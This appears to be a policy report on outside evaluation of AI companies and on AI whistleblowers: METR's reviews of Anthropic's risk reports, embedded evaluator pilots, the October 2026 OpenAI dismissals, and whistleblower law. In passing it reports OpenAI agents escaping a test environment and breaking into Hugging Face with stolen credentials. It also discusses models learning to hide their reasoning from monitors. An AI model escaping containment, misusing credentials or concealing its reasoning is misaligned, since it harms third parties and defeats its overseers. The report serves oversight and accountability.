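METR has also checked Anthropic's answers more closely. The company writes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asks METR to review them. The first review took about two months and covered the risk that a model would secretly sabotage the company's work or help cause a later disaster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it went roughly like this:

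1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, marked the passages it planned to redact, and let the team discuss them with its staff in a shared Slack channel.
2. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm or explain each one.
3. METR asked for more detail in five areas, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report.
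4. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them privately.
5. METR sent its objections, Anthropic revised the report, and METR assessed the new version.
6. Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication, and changed nothing.

Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is doing behind innocent-looking reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had no power to order this correction and could not have found the evidence from outside the company.

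The interviews were much less useful because METR had spoken to only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single volunteer could easily have been unaware of a problem.

METR's first draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

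A spring 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

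The lowest answer the 16 employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Five employees first gave an answer that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to this statement and expected Anthropic to correct it.

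METR published one review of the original report and another of the revision it expected from Anthropic. It recommends that readers use the review of the original, as it did in March after reviewing two versions of a sabotage report. This is good practice because someone who saw only the corrected report would not learn what the company had got wrong.

Anthropic could have vetoed the spring review, but it made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers might have noticed if the review had never appeared. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developers'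 intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed this review too, and again redacted nothing. That is good evidence of restraint so far, though the company might use a veto if a finding threatened a launch.

OpenAI has also acted on outside advice. METR made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of gpt-oss, a model for public download. According to METR (2025), OpenAI adopted 9 and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR believes the company at least partially addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations.

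Most of these changes improved tests and documents, and their effect on the models' safety is less clear. Some evaluators have instead looked for faults in safeguards already in use. In two three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the companies. A Redwood Research employee joined the second exercise. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, and fixing those would reduce risk more directly than correcting a report.

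### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give teams of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. The company announced METR's access on October 15. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Team and time | Subject and access | Publication |
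|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access similar to an employee's | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, using selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Its own findings |
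| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, using a handful of models | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The two companies' rules also differ:

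| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No money, but free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no money, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Scope | A broad role in checking safety practices, incidents and training | Agreed with each evaluator; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Non-public information; in Apollo's case, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
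| Disputes | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Evaluators can describe the limits on their work; Transluce can also appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Control of the report | No veto for Anthropic | Evaluators write their own reports, but OpenAI can request a delay |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

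Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Goodfire's role is closer to a technical contractor's. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes many of the terms, but welcomes the help Goodfire could give OpenAI.

### Using what employees say

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it on the record. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

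An engineer might, for example, tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that Apollo asked for confirmation and didn't get it, but they may not learn what the engineer said.

The rule could make engineers more willing to speculate, because a casual guess won't appear in a public report as a fact. It also protects readers from rumours. But asking for confirmation reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked about the monitoring system. If only four people knew about the gap, the company could probably work out who it was.

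Other rules make it harder to speak privately. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo, and that Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. An engineer who wants to report a manager's mistake may not want the company to arrange the meeting. Engineers may also have noticed that OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, whose account is in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

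Apollo could use conversations with engineers mostly to learn which records to request, much as Danish air traffic investigators check confidential reports against recordings. This would protect the engineers better than asking OpenAI to confirm what they said, but it would work only if the records exist and OpenAI hands them over.

### Reporting refused requests

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. During its six-week pilot with OpenAI, it can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

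An invented example shows why this right is valuable. Of 100 companies, 20 have a serious fault that an evaluator would certainly find with the right records. Twelve of the 20 refuse to hand over the records, and so do 8 of the 80 sound companies, which have ordinary reasons for secrecy. The evaluator finds no fault at the 12 faulty companies that refused or at any of the sound ones, so 92 companies get a clean report. Readers can learn much more from a clean report if they know about refusals:

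| What readers know | Clean reports | Share with a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about refusals | 92 | 13% |
| The company handed over the records | 72 | 0% |
| The company refused | 20 | 60% |

A company with nothing to hide has a reason to agree to evaluators' requests for records, because refusing would make it look worse. This incentive would be weaker if every company refused the same records for security reasons, since readers could then infer little from a refusal, or if evaluators didn't know which records to request.

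The right may also make life easier for engineers. An engineer who gets an awkward question can tell Transluce to file a formal request, instead of leaking a document or hiding it. But a manager who expects that a refusal will become public may be less willing to let engineers mention what records exist.

### Models that only the company uses

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It cannot publish results about such models, but its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

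This could improve candour, since engineers can discuss an unreleased model's faults without worrying that those faults will end up in the news. The committee can also ask for changes, which may matter more than publication for some findings.

Transluce's inability to publish results about OpenAI's internal models can mislead readers. If its tests work well on a released model but badly on a stronger internal one, it can publish only the good result, so its public conclusions may not apply to OpenAI's most advanced models. If OpenAI kept its strongest models internal, readers would not see results about the models that worry its staff most.

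A reasonable compromise would be to let evaluators publish a short safety conclusion about each internal model without describing its abilities or design. Another would be to release the results after an agreed time. Either could reveal something to competitors, but much less than a full report would.

### OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access

Sam Altman said in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". Critics say the pilot does not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed.

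Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has broken Altman's pledge, though he considers the evaluators credible and the work valuable. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI mentioned these commitments instead of Altman's stronger pledge because it was retreating from that pledge.

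OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Limited access is a sensible way to start, because an evaluator who studies one training run doesn't need to read every message in the company. It also reduces the damage if someone steals an evaluator's password. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, which is useful even if it cannot choose the run.

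But the critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a more complete assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### The first results from inside Anthropic

METR's team had been working for two months when Anthropic announced the team's access. The team's first major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the report from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

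METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. An outsider could have estimated some of this from public test scores, but would not have had the company's data on how its staff used AI.

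Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate reason, since a report on dangerous progress could accelerate that progress. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Writing that list was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they hid.

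Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem because another expert might have read the evidence differently. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making anything public.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning.

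These two reports were still METR's newest in late November, and Transluce's team was not due to start at OpenAI until early December. The new arrangements have detailed terms but few results. The reports contain more about what Anthropic allowed than about how its engineers felt. To judge the pilots, readers would need to know how many requests the companies refused, how many faults the evaluators found, and how many of those were fixed.

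### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can remove METR's team if it dislikes the results. METR also has only about 35 employees to check a company with thousands. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal.

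Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties could make METR less critical, although its 2026 reviews were still critical. METR secured around $71 million in funding commitments in six months, which should make free use of a company's models less important to it. Gyges objects that some of METR's funding comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic.

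US bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, but regulators can order a bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can publish or persuade the company to do. Redaction therefore reduces an AI evaluator's influence more than secrecy reduces a bank examiner's.

Research on banks gives some support to the idea that proximity improves oversight. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied the effects of a US regulator closing some of its local offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more relative to their own capital and became more likely to fail. Local supervisors had apparently known things that more distant ones did not, or noticed them sooner.

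Other evidence suggests that closeness can make supervisors lenient. State and federal examiners take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two groups rate the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. State regulators are closer to the local economy and may hesitate to hurt it, but they also differ from federal regulators in staff and resources.

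In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. His report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks, and one person he interviewed said they saw this begin within three weeks of starting the job. These were staff members' recollections, so they show how the problem can arise but not how common it was.

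This research suggests that an AI company's evaluators will learn more on site and will need protection from becoming too friendly with its staff, though none of it directly compares examiners based inside a bank with equally powerful ones who only visit. Months of daily contact could give evaluators the relational authority that Huising describes, but could also make it awkward to publish a harsh report about people they know well.

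Bank regulators rotate their lead examiners, and US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's rules for its pilots also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Rotation would be harder for METR, which has few people who can do this work, and each new person would have to learn how the company operates. An easier safeguard would be a review of the evidence and the draft report by METR staff who never work on site.

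### Legal protection for researchers without an agreement

Embedded evaluation is open only to people the company admits. Other researchers can test public models, but the company's terms of use may forbid the tests they need to run. If they run those tests anyway, they risk losing their accounts or being sued, even if they report their findings responsibly.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also avoids suspending their accounts for that research. Universities or other trusted organisations could vouch for researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal to an independent reviewer after a suspension. More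 than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

Companies reasonably worry that attackers will pose as researchers, because both may send a model similar requests. The proposal partly addresses this by judging conduct, so anyone who harms users or publishes a dangerous flaw before the company can fix it would lose the protection. Companies may still struggle to tell attackers from researchers during testing. More protection could also bring more reports, and curl's maintainers found that even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who assess them.

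A safe harbour would not give outside researchers access to internal models, training records or employees. But they could test a model without an invitation and publish without the company's approval, so they could report things that an embedded evaluator might have to leave out. They could also repeat the evaluator's tests on a model after its release. If they found serious faults that the evaluator had missed, readers would have a reason to trust the evaluator's next report less.

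## Whistleblower cases and their effect on colleagues

Outside researchers can test a public model, but only people inside the company know what happened while it was being built. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in their organisation to someone who might act on it, such as a manager, regulator or journalist. If the employer then dismisses the whistleblower, colleagues may become more careful about what they tell any reviewer.

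### What colleagues infer from a dismissal

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to tell an outside evaluator about a gap in her company's monitoring. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes staff for being frank with evaluators, and a 90% chance that it punishes only real leaks. The company then dismisses a colleague who often spoke to evaluators, and gives no details. She thinks this had a 50% chance of happening if the company punishes frankness and a 10% chance if it punishes only leaks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it punishes frankness is now

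(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%.

If a company that punishes frankness would dismiss her one time in five, her risk of dismissal for speaking up has risen from 2% to about 7%. Her estimate would be the same if her colleague really had leaked secrets, because she cannot see the evidence, so even a justified dismissal can frighten honest staff.

If the employer explained what the colleague did, an engineer would lower her estimate of the risk of talking to evaluators, but privacy, a possible lawsuit or the need to protect the secret may prevent that. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would also help, because she would no longer have to infer the rule from what happened to the colleague.

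### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

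The three were concerned about monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought. Korbak had studied why models like Astra had become harder to monitor. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to stop monitorability from getting worse. They raised the issue inside OpenAI, and their jobs also involved talking to outside safety groups. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say Balesni discussed his work with executives and board members, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

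On September 1, the technology news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says the technique was supposed to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak. In September, its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

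The Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. A week later the three published their letter and gave separate explanations on social media:

| | Work at OpenAI | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | METR's technical contact | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR |
| Wang | Safety cases | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email |
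| Balesni | Commitments between companies on monitorability | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests |

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies while he worked on it. Wang says the company gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and repeated her request.

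All three deny leaking to The Information and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that on October 9 the company added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to speak up. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard.

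OpenAI has not said what information each person mishandled, which policy each one broke or whether any harm followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) pointed out some of these gaps two days after the news broke. Later reports named Greenblatt as the outside contact but did not describe what the three had told him. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, so their use doesn't show whether a leak occurred.

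Korbak may have thought his messages to METR were part of his job, and the company may have sincerely thought they broke its rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was retaliation without seeing the messages and the policies, so it remains an allegation.

### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

The letter argues that OpenAI's abrupt dismissals and unclear explanation were "chilling the open culture" of the company. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

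They were well placed to hear what colleagues thought, but they also had reasons to see the effect as large. Nobody has published how often OpenAI staff contacted evaluators before and after October 1, or how many questions staff declined to answer. METR could record both during its assessments at the company. Another public appeal by staff would be a rougher test. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Far fewer names on a similar petition would suggest that people had become more cautious, or that fewer of them agreed.

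The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to stop working with METR or to restrict evaluators' access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, but these limited staff conversations more tightly than critics wanted. Outside evaluation at the company therefore continued after the dismissals, but the informal contact that Korbak and Balesni valued may have become rarer.

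On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. They asked what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. These details come from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

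The politicians' letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had raised their concern internally with the right people, so making it easier to raise concerns would not have been enough.

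On the day of the politicians' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This gives some support to the two employees' warning. But it is easier to build a monitor for a known attack than for the next one.

OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that he had also written an internal memo about his concerns and refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. Mowshowitz warns that this was only one side of the story. In both cases, OpenAI and its researchers disagreed about what staff could share with outside experts, and the disagreement became public only after someone had lost their job.

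### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI could also put pressure on people who had already left. In 2024 the public learned that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days lost the profit-sharing units they had received as part of their pay, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a collection of reports on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the annual events where they could sell their units, so even people who had signed had a reason to stay quiet.

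After criticism, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit for this but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". These terms probably affected far more people than a single dismissal would, since they applied to staff who had never raised a concern. OpenAI could also undo the terms with one announcement, while the fear that follows a dismissal is much harder to undo.

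In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", with two signatories from Google DeepMind. It asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) says about half the signatories stayed anonymous, a sign that they did not feel safe giving their names.

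VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the text, whose signatories wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a familiar sequence at technology companies. Executives back a safety team at first, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its funding. Some employees then speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer gives Meta and Google as earlier examples. Staff who watch this happen may conclude that speaking out achieves little, which could keep them quiet even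 if they don't expect punishment.

### Theranos and Twitter

Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, gave patients unreliable results. Two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw its devices fail quality checks and told their superiors. Shultz wrote to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2014 and received an insulting reply from the company's president. He had also written to New York State's health department under a false name. He and Cheung resigned that year and later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal.

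Theranos did not dismiss Shultz or Cheung, but its lawyers threatened both after they left. Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, although his grandfather sat on the company's board. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own device. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

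Despite the legal threats, a former laboratory director was also talking to Carreyrou. Cheung's complaint was especially useful because she sent specific technical claims to an agency that could enter the laboratory and check them. An employee with a similar complaint about an AI model may have no such agency to write to.

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security, told other executives that the company's security was much worse than it admitted, and Twitter dismissed him in January 2022. In July he complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and in September he testified to the Senate. Among other things, he said that far too many employees had access to Twitter's live systems. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership.

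Zatko had signed a settlement that restricted what he could say publicly but made an exception for government investigations and testimony to Congress. He could therefore take his claims to people who could demand Twitter's records. His colleagues' reaction is hard to judge because Elon Musk bought the company in October and soon dismissed about half its staff.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon gave up his equity and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months, to warn the public. His departure is often mentioned alongside these cases, but it did not involve retaliation. He wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed.

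Dozens of members of Congress then called for action, though one senior Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Coxon's warning was about the technology in general, so it contained no specific fault for a reviewer to check or an engineer to fix.

His colleagues' openness suggests that Anthropic's staff felt able to discuss these dangers under their own names. It is weaker evidence that they would report a fault in their employer's work. Executives at AI companies have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, so an engineer who agrees with them risks less than one who says her manager skipped a test.

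### Retaliation rates and famous cases

Surveys give very different estimates of how often employers punish people who report problems. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, asks employees whether they have reported misconduct and whether they suffered for it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the rights of US federal employees, asked them a similar question. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and what happened to the employees who exposed them.

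| Source | People covered | Share who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2013 | US employees who had reported misconduct | 21% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 | US employees who had reported misconduct | 79% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal employees whose employer knew they had made a report | About a third, including threats |
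| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% |

The rise from 21% to 79% in seven years is probably too large to be explained by changes in behaviour alone. The later survey may have reached different people or counted milder treatment, such as exclusion from meetings. All four figures rely mainly on whistleblowers' own accounts, and few employers would agree that they had retaliated. The surveys are good evidence that many people who report problems believe they suffer for it, but they do not establish an exact rate.

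The fraud cases are also unusual because the public knows about them. Whistleblowers tend to become famous after internal channels have failed, since an engineer whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to call a reporter. Suppose 1,000 engineers raise a concern with their managers:

| | Engineers | Suffer retaliation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager fixes the problem | 900 | 45 | 5% |
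| Manager does not, and the engineer stays quiet | 90 | 42 | 47% |
| Manager does not, and the engineer goes to the press | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

With these invented numbers, newspaper readers would see retaliation in 80% of the cases they read about, although it happened in fewer than 10% of all cases. Engineers read the same newspapers, so famous cases can make them more afraid than they need to be. A company could correct this by telling its staff how many concerns they raised each year, how many it acted on, and what later happened to the people who raised them.

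A low retaliation rate can also be misleading, because a workplace where most people are too afraid to raise a concern can have very few cases of retaliation. Companies need to publish the number of reports along with the rate, and to ask in anonymous surveys how many people saw a problem and did not report it.

### What the law protects

Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, an opinion piece by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, points out that many engineering societies' codes of ethics require members to put public safety first. The National Society of Professional Engineers also told its members to report safety violations to outside authorities if nobody inside their organization would act. But a code of ethics does not stop an employer from firing an engineer who follows it. That protection has to come from the law, which has been extended one subject at a time.

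California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law written for whistleblowers at advanced AI companies. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
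- the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by ignoring the safety framework that the law makes large developers publish and follow.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through certain causes such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

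If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the employer gives a different reason for the dismissal and holds most of the evidence.

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California assesses catastrophic risks. Her position under SB 53 depends on both the concern and the person she tells:

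| Concern | Person she tells | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Her manager or the attorney general | Yes |
| A new design makes the model's reasoning harder to read, which breaks no law or published promise | Her manager or the attorney general | Only if the danger is specific and substantial enough |
| Either concern | An outside evaluator | Probably not |

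An engineer who reports that her company skipped a legally required test has the easier case, because the company has broken the law and she doesn't need to show that anyone was in danger. A new design may be more dangerous than a skipped test, but the harm is uncertain and could be years away. If she reports the design, a court might decide that she had reasonable cause to see a specific danger, or that she had a general disagreement with her employer. She would have to take the risk of reporting it before knowing how a court would rule.

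California's law does not list evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected disclosures, so Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with outside groups probably would not have been protected, even if they were entirely about catastrophic risk. Their warnings inside the company might have been protected if the danger was specific enough. California could extend protection to some outside conversations by adding evaluators that have a written agreement with the company to the list.

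European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and also colleagues who might suffer retaliation for their connection with the whistleblower. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. A whistleblower can also go straight to the authorities, including the European Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous reporting tool.

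The directive protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It also requires a suspected breach of the rules, so it could again fail to protect the engineer worried about the new design. It works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little for someone who works in San Francisco.

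A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more of these cases. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and it would stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. In September 2026, Solender reported that the House had four working days left before the elections and that its Republican leaders showed no sign of planning broad AI legislation. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

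### Whether protection and rewards bring useful reports

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government usually receives 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Nader says the government has recovered more than $60 billion since Congress strengthened the law in 1986. That total does not show how much of the fraud would have come out anyway.

Dyck and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of rewards by comparing industries. Health care fraud is often committed against the government, so employees in that industry can more often claim a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample but only 14% of the frauds elsewhere. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways. The study also covers only frauds that somebody discovered.

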